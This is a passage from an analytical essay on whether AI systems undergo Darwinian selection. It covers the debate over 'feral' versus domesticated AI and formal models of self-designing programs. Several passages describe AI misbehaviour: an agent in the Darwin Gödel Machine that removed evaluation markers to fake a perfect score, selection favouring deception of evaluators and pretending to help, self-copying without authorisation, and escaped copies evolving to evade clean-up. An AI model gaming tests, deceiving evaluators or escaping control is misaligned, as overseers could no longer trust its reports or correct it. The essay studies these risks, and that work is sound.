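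The defenders' best reply is that the experiments may not generalise either, because they study models that people can still test and correct, while the worry is about systems that people could not control. Pessimists argue that human evolution is our only example of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that early humans, too, would have looked as though they were pursuing reproductive success. This is a good reason not to extrapolate too confidently from today's models, but a much weaker reason to extrapolate from evolution, which differs from AI training in more ways than present training probably differs from future training.

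### A possibility or a probability?

The cautious conclusion still holds despite all these objections. Humans show that a process can favour one result for a very long time and produce minds that want something else, and one example is enough to show that this is possible. The aggressive hens are another example of selection producing something that nobody wanted.

The bold conclusion requires knowing how often the outcome occurs, and we can learn little about that from a single case. If you draw one red ball from an urn, you learn that the urn contains red balls but very little about how many. The objections to premise 3 weaken the inference further, because they give reasons to think that AI systems are drawn from a different urn.

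Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they do not rely on counting cases. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they acknowledge differences between the two processes but stress that both blindly adjust internal settings until the outward behaviour is right. Many different goals could produce the right behaviour during training, and most of them might lead to different behaviour later. This is a serious argument, but it now depends on which of those goals training tends to produce rather than on evolution, and training need not be equally likely to produce each one.

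It also depends on how closely a system's goals must match what people want. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that humanity's survival would require 100 bits of precision, or about one possibility in 10^30 by the measure of optimisation described earlier. The pessimist thinks current methods might supply only a few bits. The optimist suspects that much less precision is needed and that a reasonable approximation would do. Human evolution cannot settle the disagreement, because we cannot learn from it how close the match must be or how close gradient descent will come.

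## Do AI systems form populations that evolve?

The population claim is about how AI systems change from one to the next as people copy some, modify others and abandon the rest. The idea that machines might evolve arose soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would one day rule the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. Boudry and Friederich point out that many such early predictions treated evolution as progress towards perfection, with machines as the next stage. Hendrycks's 2023 argument does not rely on this mistaken view of evolution.

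### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different tasks.
2. Each version will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs, or imitate a rival's product.
3. Some versions will spread more than others. Accuracy and low cost help a system spread, but so does being hard to switch off.
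4. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, and natural selection will act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example when it benefits relatives or when others can return the favour. AI systems are not our relatives, and once they are far more capable than we are, we will have little to offer them.
6. Competition between companies and between countries will therefore favour selfish AI systems, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

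Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He imagines one system that is easy to switch off and another so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The embedded one is more likely to survive. He also compares a system that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second has more options, so he expects it to do better in competition.

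Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object to inferring selfishness from natural selection. Lewontin's conditions also hold when a breeder decides which dogs have puppies, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient, partly because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the broad sense and then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between blind and deliberate selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, a view Godfrey-Smith shares, but the difference affects which traits will spread.

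### How Darwinian is AI development?

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treated natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Paradigm cases do well on all of these dimensions, while marginal cases fall short on some. For example, most computer viruses copy themselves but do not mutate, and empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring.

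Boudry and Friederich use this scheme to argue that AI development is closer to the margin than Hendrycks supposes. One reason is that AI developers take ideas from rivals, especially where companies publish their models. Animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, so their lineages form a branching tree, whereas this borrowing joins separate AI lineages together. If one company's chatbot gains users because of a memory feature and every rival copies the feature within a month, the feature has spread but the lineage that started it has gained little.

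Borrowing does not prevent evolution, however. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Borrowing may only mean that we should track what happens to features rather than to whole systems.

AI systems can also change in large leaps, because engineers can replace a whole design at once. The clearest cases of natural selection build on small changes. Engineers also use foresight in selecting which variants survive, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters more than foresight in producing the variants. Even if every variant arose at random, an intelligent selector could decide which traits spread.

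If a population has a marginal position in Darwinian space, we can't predict its traits from what usually happens in the wild, and have to find out who is selecting and what they want. Its marginal position doesn't make it safe.

### Domestication and going feral

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems have been domesticated so far, since people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

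Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select systems for killing efficiently, and they would be as domesticated as a pet dog. Breeders also may not understand what they are breeding. People have bred potatoes that turned out to be poisonous because they could not see which dormant genes they had reactivated. Boudry and Friederich grant that deep learning may put engineers back in this position, judging a system by its results without understanding how it works.

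Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that competition prevents companies from selecting for safety by pointing to aviation, where competing airlines became much safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. These examples show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but they are less reassuring about AI. Airline passengers know they will be on the plane, whereas an AI system might mainly endanger people who never bought it. Buyers would then have less reason to pay for safety, and more would depend on regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

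If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that return to breeding on their own, and concede that it could gravely endanger human societies. It could happen by accident or because someone arranged it. They add that systems that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection, since sufficiently intelligent ones might plan their own redesign. That may not be very reassuring, because such systems could still design their successors for purposes we dislike.

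### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute continued in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in April 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) warned that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution in their components, learning rules and conditions of use. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

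Tierra, a long-running example of artificial evolution, illustrates the ecosystem scenario on a small scale. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes it as a simulated world in which small programs, given no goal, copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of those parasites. Tierra's designers kept it sealed off from other computers, so it shows what unsupervised selection can produce, but not that such programs could survive outside.

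Müller and colleagues argue that harm of this kind does not require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects although it has no mind. A population of self-copying programs could therefore cause such harm long before any of them matched human intelligence.

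### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) produces and improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one as a parent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents. Since the agents write software, an improvement can also make them better at modifying themselves.

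The procedure gives the system the following position in Darwinian space.

| Dimension | Animals in the wild | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | One or two parents | One parent for each new agent |
| Copying | Faithful, with occasional mutations | Exact, apart from the changes the language model writes |
| Source of success | Largely the animal's own features | Largely the agent's own code, since the benchmarks are shared |
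| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small or large |
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Changes meant to improve the agent |
| Criterion for success | Nobody sets one | The researchers' benchmarks |
| Control of reproduction | The animals | The researchers' program |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer than the chatbot market to a paradigm case of an evolving population in its ancestry and copying, because rival agents do not borrow from one another when they reproduce. But its variation is directed, and people control both the criterion for success and the reproduction.

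Müller and colleagues present the experiment as a sign that AI development is moving gradually towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, because people chose the benchmarks and no agent reproduces on its own outside the experiment. He is right about what separates the two scenarios, but a benchmark chosen by people can still favour something they did not want. An agent that found a way to pass the tests without fixing the bugs would leave more descendants than one that tried to fix them and failed the tests, just as the aggressive hens did well under a breeder who counted only eggs.

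### Can breeders keep control?

The main theoretical disagreement is whether domestication would last. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect the farmer's control over the animal. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. This selection could therefore weaken developers' control over the systems.

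Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ability automatically creates a desire for power, but a weak one to the worry about control, because a chess program has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on. An AI system that can write software and understand people would be more dangerous if it ever tried to escape, for whatever reason, because those abilities would help it succeed.

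Another disagreement is about who counts as a breeder. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can modify and copy it, and Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which countless people bred crops and dogs without any central plan. He argues that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. That seems right if their tastes differ, but having many breeders offers little protection if most of them reward the same thing, such as keeping users engaged. Boudry accepts that this could cause social harm and compares it to the design of addictive cigarettes, but he attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind selection.

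In July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) added that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports the point about tests. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That shows the method can be useful, but a bad potato crop reaches far fewer people than a popular AI system does.

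Deception raises a similar problem. Boudry contends that a deceptive language model only imitates deceptive people. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread because the trick works. Boudry sees no such link between a deployed model's future and whether it deceives anyone. Yet he also says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and he counts this as selection against deception. If so, a model's future depends partly on whether its developers notice the deception. This selection removes detectable deception most efficiently, and could leave less detectable deception behind. That may not happen in practice, and Boudry is entitled to ask for evidence that deceptive variants do better over many generations.

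### When containment is imperfect

Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control self-copying AI will favour variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose, for example, that a million copies of an escaped program are running, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. In each round, a clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of those with the change. The survivors then multiply tenfold.

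| Round | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 99,990 | 500 | 100,490 |
| 2 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 12,499 |
| 3 | about 1,000 | 12,500 | about 13,500 |
| 4 | about 100 | 62,500 | about 62,600 |

For two rounds the clean-up seems to be succeeding. By the sixth there are more than 1.5 million copies, nearly all of them hidden.

The case also suggests that Müller and colleagues go too far in saying that control must be perfect. If the clean-up deleted 95% of the hidden copies, their number would halve each round until they too disappeared. Control only has to be strong enough to make every variant decline in number, including new ones that appear during the clean-up, though that is still demanding.

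Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits one exception, since early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems on our side. His argument then depends on those systems remaining well behaved, which is in dispute.

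### Timing and precaution

Part of the disagreement is about timing rather than evolutionary theory. Both sides expect selection without human control to be dangerous, and Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. But in his letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, he argues that Müller and colleagues overstate how close we are to that point.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. To evolve, a population of self-copying systems would also need heritable differences and enough time outside human control for selection to act on them. The experiments make the ecosystem scenario more plausible, but they do not show how soon it might arrive.

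In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with an immensely long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. On that reading, the comparison is about prevention and is not evidence that AI has already evolved dangerous traits.

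They also appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They say that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks this principle ignores what we lose by restricting a technology. He points to the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, even though COVID-19 itself caused far more clots.

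His objection is weak against the measure they agree on, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, because it is hard to see what great benefit the ban would prevent. It is stronger against wider restrictions. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. That is hard to reconcile with publishing models that anyone can download and copy, so we could lose considerable benefits.

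### Measuring the danger

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
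- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
- Something favours certain variants, such as benchmark scores, market success or evading detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has persistence, variation and selection, but its agents do not control their own reproduction. It would therefore show up in an assessment of this kind but not count as feral. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record each system's lineage, and to rule out agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

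These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions, not measurements. A measure from epidemiology might help, the average number of new infections each infected person causes. For AI, the equivalent would be the average number of surviving copies each copy leaves. If it is above one, the population grows. In the clean-up example it is 0.1 for the ordinary copies and 5 for the hidden ones, so investigators could detect the danger in the first round, while the total is still falling, but only if they tracked the variants separately. Lineage records would help them do that.

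### Selection for pleasing people

Hendrycks's critics can also argue that selection in the market will make AI submissive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 essay, expects selection for usefulness to have this effect. It starts from the fact that organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die. Natural selection gave them internal substitutes for itself, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Language models do not have to maintain themselves this way. They produce text for other people, and their goals come from users' prompts, so the essay concludes that they lack any drive for survival or dominance.

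The forecast of submissive AI fits the market for chatbots better than Hendrycks's prediction does, at least as long as users do the choosing. But the argument also supports Boudry and Friederich's concession. An AI system that had to earn its own computing time or cease to exist would be in much the same position as an organism, and selection could give it similar drives.

Such drives might also arise without selection. Some researchers argue that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might protect itself just to finish a task. This argument does not depend on AI systems forming a population, though *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects it and Boudry thinks it is weak.

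### Could humans and AI evolve as one?

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that selection might come to act on humans and AI together. Evolution has produced combined individuals before, such as the complex cells of plants and animals, which descend from a merger of two microbes. For something similar to happen with AI, differences between human–AI partnerships would have to affect how many children people have, and the children would have to inherit those partnerships. Children already resemble their parents, and Rainey notes that inheriting the AI half would be simple, since the algorithms on the parents' devices could be copied to their children's.

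Suppose that children receive a copy of their mother's AI assistant, and that one kind of assistant gives medical advice that raises the average number of surviving children by 5%. If half the families start with it, about 62% will have it after ten generations, other things being equal. Selection would be acting on the pair, because the extra surviving children depend on both the mother and the assistant.

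That would take roughly 250 years and require families to keep their own assistants throughout. At present, companies replace everyone's assistant whenever they release a new version, which wipes out the inherited differences that selection needs. Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence could turn humans and AI into a single unit of selection. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the idea as speculative. Dependence alone would not be enough, because people could rely completely on AI and still all use the same system.

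## What do mathematical models of AI evolution predict?

Boudry, Müller and their colleagues argued about AI populations mostly in words. Several papers from 2026 turn parts of the argument into equations. The equations make it easier to see which assumptions a prediction depends on, but we can't learn from them whether AI systems will evolve dangerous traits.

### Programs that design their successors

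Harris's model, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces random mutation with design. Every possible program is a point on an endlessly branching tree. A program m proposes a successor n with probability Q(n, m), which depends only on m's code. People decide how much computing power to give m's successors, which is m's fitness, f(m), but they don't control what the programs design. Harris treats a successor as the output of running a program and does not assume that the programs want anything.

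The model assumes that no lineage returns to an earlier program. This is a reasonable simplification, because the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. But this assumption means that the population need not settle into a balance between selection and mutation, as it usually does in the biological model behind survival of the flattest.

Fitness can fall indefinitely. Harris's simplest example is a tree without branches, in which every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, so people have no better program to choose.

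Average fitness can fall even when programs compete. Suppose a population starts with one copy each of two programs, A and B. A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Average fitness is 3 at first. The next generation has four descendants of A and two of B, so average fitness falls to 1.33. It then climbs towards 2 as B's descendants make up more of the population, but never returns to 3.

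Harris measures a program's long-run success by its lineage exponent:

g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Here Z(s) is the number of descendants after s generations, so g is roughly the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. A always has four descendants, so its exponent is 1, while B has 2^s, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a higher exponent eventually makes up almost the whole population, even if its founder was less fit.

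A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its descendants. The exponent can therefore fall along a line of descent but can't rise.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness will rise to its maximum under a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and its only successors are further locked copies.

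If η is 0.1 in our example, a tenth of A's successors are locked copies with a fitness of 4.

| Generation | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.98 |

Locked copies of a very fit program multiply quickly and lose no successors to bad designs. In each generation, at least a fraction η of the successors of unlocked programs are also locked copies. Even a tiny η is enough, though the effect takes longer when η is smaller.

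The proof also requires a ceiling on fitness. Without one, a new program could be so successful that its successors far outnumbered the earlier locked copies, even if most of the successors were useless. Average fitness is not guaranteed to settle at the maximum under a weaker condition, in which every program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself.

Developers could approximate locking by continuing to run old versions unchanged. The guarantee would disappear if they retired every old version when a new one came out, or if a program's fitness depended on which other programs were common. Harris leaves out communication between programs, responses to human behaviour and the borrowing of code between lineages.

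### Why selection can favour deception

Fitness in this model is what people give a program, which may differ from what the program is worth to them. Harris considers the case in which deceiving evaluators adds to fitness:

f = f_C + f_D

A program's fitness has two parts, one from real capability and one from deception. For example, capability might contribute up to 6 and deception up to 3. The most capable honest program then has a fitness of 6, while a deceptive program with a capability of 5 can have a fitness of 8. If both copied themselves exactly, the deceptive lineage would grow about 18 times as much as the honest one over ten generations. But the highest possible fitness is 9, which requires the most capability and the most deception. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, the population approaches that maximum.

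This result assumes that a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor, and that deception benefits a program regardless of its capability. If evaluators caught deception so often that it reduced programs' computing power on average, selection would favour honesty.

Harris suggests basing fitness on automated tests, so that programs gain nothing by deceiving people, but he accepts that programs may still exploit the tests. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use. People who trust such a score are still misled, so automated testing may help less than Harris hopes.

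High average fitness also offers little protection if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. Harris points out that expected harm could then remain enormous even if bad programs became extremely rare.

### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao ask how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes. In terms of the nesting birds, suppose the probability of a dry year rises permanently from 40% to 60%. The best behaviour, by probability matching, is now to nest by the river 60% of the time. One bird in 10,000 already does so, and the rest still do so 40% of the time. The population can adapt in three ways:

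- Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour. The population adapts only as the better-adapted lineage spreads.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In each generation, the other lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one.
- Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage also tries out n variants of its behaviour before learning. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best.

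They measure progress by growth regret, the long-run growth lost through imperfect behaviour. It eventually shrinks at these rates per generation:

Darwinian: 2Δ

Lamarckian: −2 log(1 − λ)

Agent-directed: −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G

Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, about 0.081 here, and G is the average gain from keeping the best variant. The table gives the average number of generations needed in the simulations, with λ at 10% and ρ at 50%.

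| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow in this model mainly because the better-adapted lineage starts out so rare. The model has no mutation, so if that lineage were absent, selection could not produce it.

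Lo and Zhao prove that if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8% in this example, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution the slowest. With slower learning, Darwinian evolution can eventually overtake Lamarckian evolution, because learning gradually removes the differences between lineages that selection acts on. But this might hardly matter, because even with λ at 5%, Lamarckian evolution would reduce regret to 1% of its original value in about 45 generations, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. Darwinian evolution would overtake it only when regret had fallen to roughly 10^(−14) of its original value.

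The advantage of agent-directed evolution over Lamarckian evolution is almost an assumption of the model, because both include the same learning and the model's variants never make behaviour worse. Real software changes often make behaviour worse, and an evaluator may not notice. The ranking is also based on generations, not time or money. If testing ten variants took ten times as long as testing one, using ten would slow this population down. Even an unlimited number of variants would not double the rate per generation achieved with one, because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

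### Fast progress in the wrong direction

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. The lineage approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, so its measured progress looks just as good, and trying more variants only gets it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

The effect depends on how far the evaluator's target is from the best share of river nests. If the best share is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%, regret falls from 0.081 to about 0.005 and stays there. If the target is 30%, regret rises to about 0.19, more than double its starting value.

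Selection can eventually correct the evaluator's error, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster. The correction takes much longer when the error is small, although a small error also does less harm. If the lineage with the right behaviour starts at one in 10,000, it needs about 50 generations to become the majority when the evaluator's target is 30%, and about 1,800 when the target is 55%.

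The correction works only if reproduction depends on real outcomes and at least one system already behaves correctly. If a company chose which systems to copy using the same faulty test that guided their improvement, selection would reinforce the error.

### Helping people as insurance

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an AI agent that can either pursue its assigned task or follow a rule of conduct. In this model, a lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead, so an AI lineage may need to mix the two behaviours to survive.

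Lo and Zhao model the evolution of AI systems in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Each copy of a system either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people, which the paper calls the aligned action, or spends everything on making more copies. In each generation, a problem such as a fault in shared weights has a probability p of disabling all the copies in a lineage at once. People can restore some of the disabled copies, and may prefer the ones that helped.

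Suppose helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, shared failures happen in 2% of generations, and after each failure people restore all the helpful copies and no others. The first failure wipes out a lineage that never helps, while one that always helps survives but grows slowly. The best share of copies helping in each generation is 20%. After 49 ordinary generations and one failure, a lineage with that share is about 13 times as large as one in which every copy helps.

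The general formula, when people offer restoration but no other reward, is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Negative results count as zero, and results above one count as one. The variable s measures how accurately people direct their help. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so at 50% they make no distinction. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the AI's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it. The second term represents help that reaches selfish copies by mistake, and the third represents self-repair, which makes human help less valuable.

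| Accuracy of human help | Self-repair relative to human repair | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

With these parameter values, helping disappears if people's accuracy is below about 86%, even if the AI can't repair itself. It also disappears if self-repair reaches about 20% of human repair, however accurate people are. Dependence on people is therefore not enough to sustain helping. The general benefit to AI of a thriving human population is not enough either, because selfish lineages share that benefit without helping.

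People can remove both limits by also giving resources in ordinary generations, equal to a fraction B of what a selfish copy produces. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, helpful copies do at least as well as selfish ones in ordinary times, and selection favours helping all the time. At 90% accuracy, a B of 12.5% would be enough in our example. The amount given would have to grow with what AI systems can earn for themselves.

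### When the help that survives is too little

Selection favours the amount of help that is best for AI lineages, which may be less than people need. The paper assumes that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, that selfish activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

If a unit of helpful activity does nine times as much good as a unit of selfish activity does harm, and the influence of AI has no upper limit, people need at least 10% of AI activity to be helpful. With the same costs and failure rates as before, and self-repair at 5% of human repair, some helping survives if people's accuracy is above 89%, but it reaches the required 10% only if accuracy is above 96%. At 92%, only about 5% of AI activity would be helpful, and if AI could also outgrow the human population without human help, that population would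 eventually shrink towards zero.

In the model, an AI population that can't repair itself is less dangerous. As the human population declines, fewer people are available to restore AI after failures, so the AI population shrinks too and the human population can recover.

When AI can repair itself, the outcome can depend on chance. Helping rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52% of runs in one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions. The paper compares two runs that differed only in the timing and number of failures. Humans flourished in the run with five failures in the first human generation and declined in the run with one. The extra failures slowed AI's growth, which gave the human population time to grow and made its help more valuable.

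Punishment can also encourage helping, but it can backfire. In the paper's example, evaluators misjudge 10% of copies. Helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Copies judged selfish lose part of their growth as a penalty. Selfish copies do best if the penalty is 10%, helpful ones if it is 30%, and pretenders if it is 90%. Very harsh penalties favour pretending because evaluators sometimes punish helpful copies by mistake, while successful pretenders avoid punishment.

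### What the coevolution model depends on

Several assumptions matter a great deal:

- Copies within a lineage choose independently, so some help while others do not. If they all acted alike, selection would favour either full help or none. With accurate human help and the earlier costs, self-repair would then eliminate helping once it passed about 0.6% of human repair, instead of 20%. This is worrying because copies with the same weights may well behave alike.
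- People keep distinguishing helpful systems from selfish ones. If checking is costly and those who do not check benefit equally, selection among people favours not checking. Laws or institutions could prevent this, but the model does not include them.
- Self-repair stays expensive. AI lineages that can buy it cheaply enough will invest in it and stop helping. A growing AI population can have the same effect if it has to share a fixed amount of human help.
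- The main results on human survival assume that AI behaviour quickly reaches the level selection favours. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close. Technology and law would surely change many times in such a period.

Nobody has good estimates of the model's quantities, especially the probability of a failure that disables a whole lineage. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-repair and no regular payment. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. With a regular payment of 20%, the figure rose to 36.4%. Without payment, but with more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the amount of help people need, it was 99.7%. They warn that these figures are not probabilities of human survival. The result appears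 to depend more on the choice of assumptions than on the general idea of insurance.

### Experiments with evolving agents

The papers by Harris and by Lo and Zhao rely on proofs and simulations, so their predictions still need testing on real AI systems. In an early experiment on a related question, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied whether cooperation would develop over generations of language-model agents.

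The agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent chose how much of its resources to give to another, which received twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved. The group did best if everyone gave generously, but each agent had an incentive to keep what it had. After each generation, the richer half of the 12 agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The strategies were therefore heritable, although the models' weights never changed.

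In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more over ten generations than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to earn even more. Results also differed between runs of the same model.

The same survival rule applied to all three models, so the differences between them must have come from how they played and which strategies they wrote. This fits Harris's distinction between fitness, which people control, and the design of successors, which they do not. It also means that someone who knew only the survival rule could not have predicted how much the agents would cooperate. These models are old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

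The Darwin Gödel Machine, a year later, went further by letting agents rewrite their own code. The share of tasks its best agents solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. This supports the prediction that directed variation can improve measured performance quickly, though the agent that removed the markers improved towards the wrong target. The experiment did not test the insurance model. That would require lineages that fail together and people who choose which copies to restore. Researchers could do this on a small scale by varying how accurately the restorers identify helpful agents, then checking whether helping disappears near the predicted threshold.

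## Do trained models pursue what their training rewarded?

Once training ends, rewards no longer change a network's weights, and the network goes on working without them. If it earned high rewards in training, any of these could be true of it:

- It seeks reward, and does whatever it expects to score well.
- It seeks something that went with reward in training, such as users' approval.
- It has habits that earned reward, and seeks nothing.

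The hypothetical chatbot could flatter for any of these reasons. Researchers could not tell which from its answers in training, but they might be able to by observing how it answers in new situations.

| New circumstance | If it seeks reward | If it seeks approval | If it flatters from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the scoring program now favours bluntness, though users still enjoy flattery | Becomes blunt | Keeps flattering | Keeps flattering |
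| A user finds flattery annoying, though the scoring program still favours it | Keeps flattering | Becomes blunt | Keeps flattering |

The last column assumes a simple habit. If the training text contained many examples of people asking for frank answers and getting them, a chatbot without goals might also become blunt on request. A good test therefore needs a situation unlike those in training.

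### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. It calls a trained network an optimiser only if the network searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimiser", and "learned optimiser" has the same meaning here.

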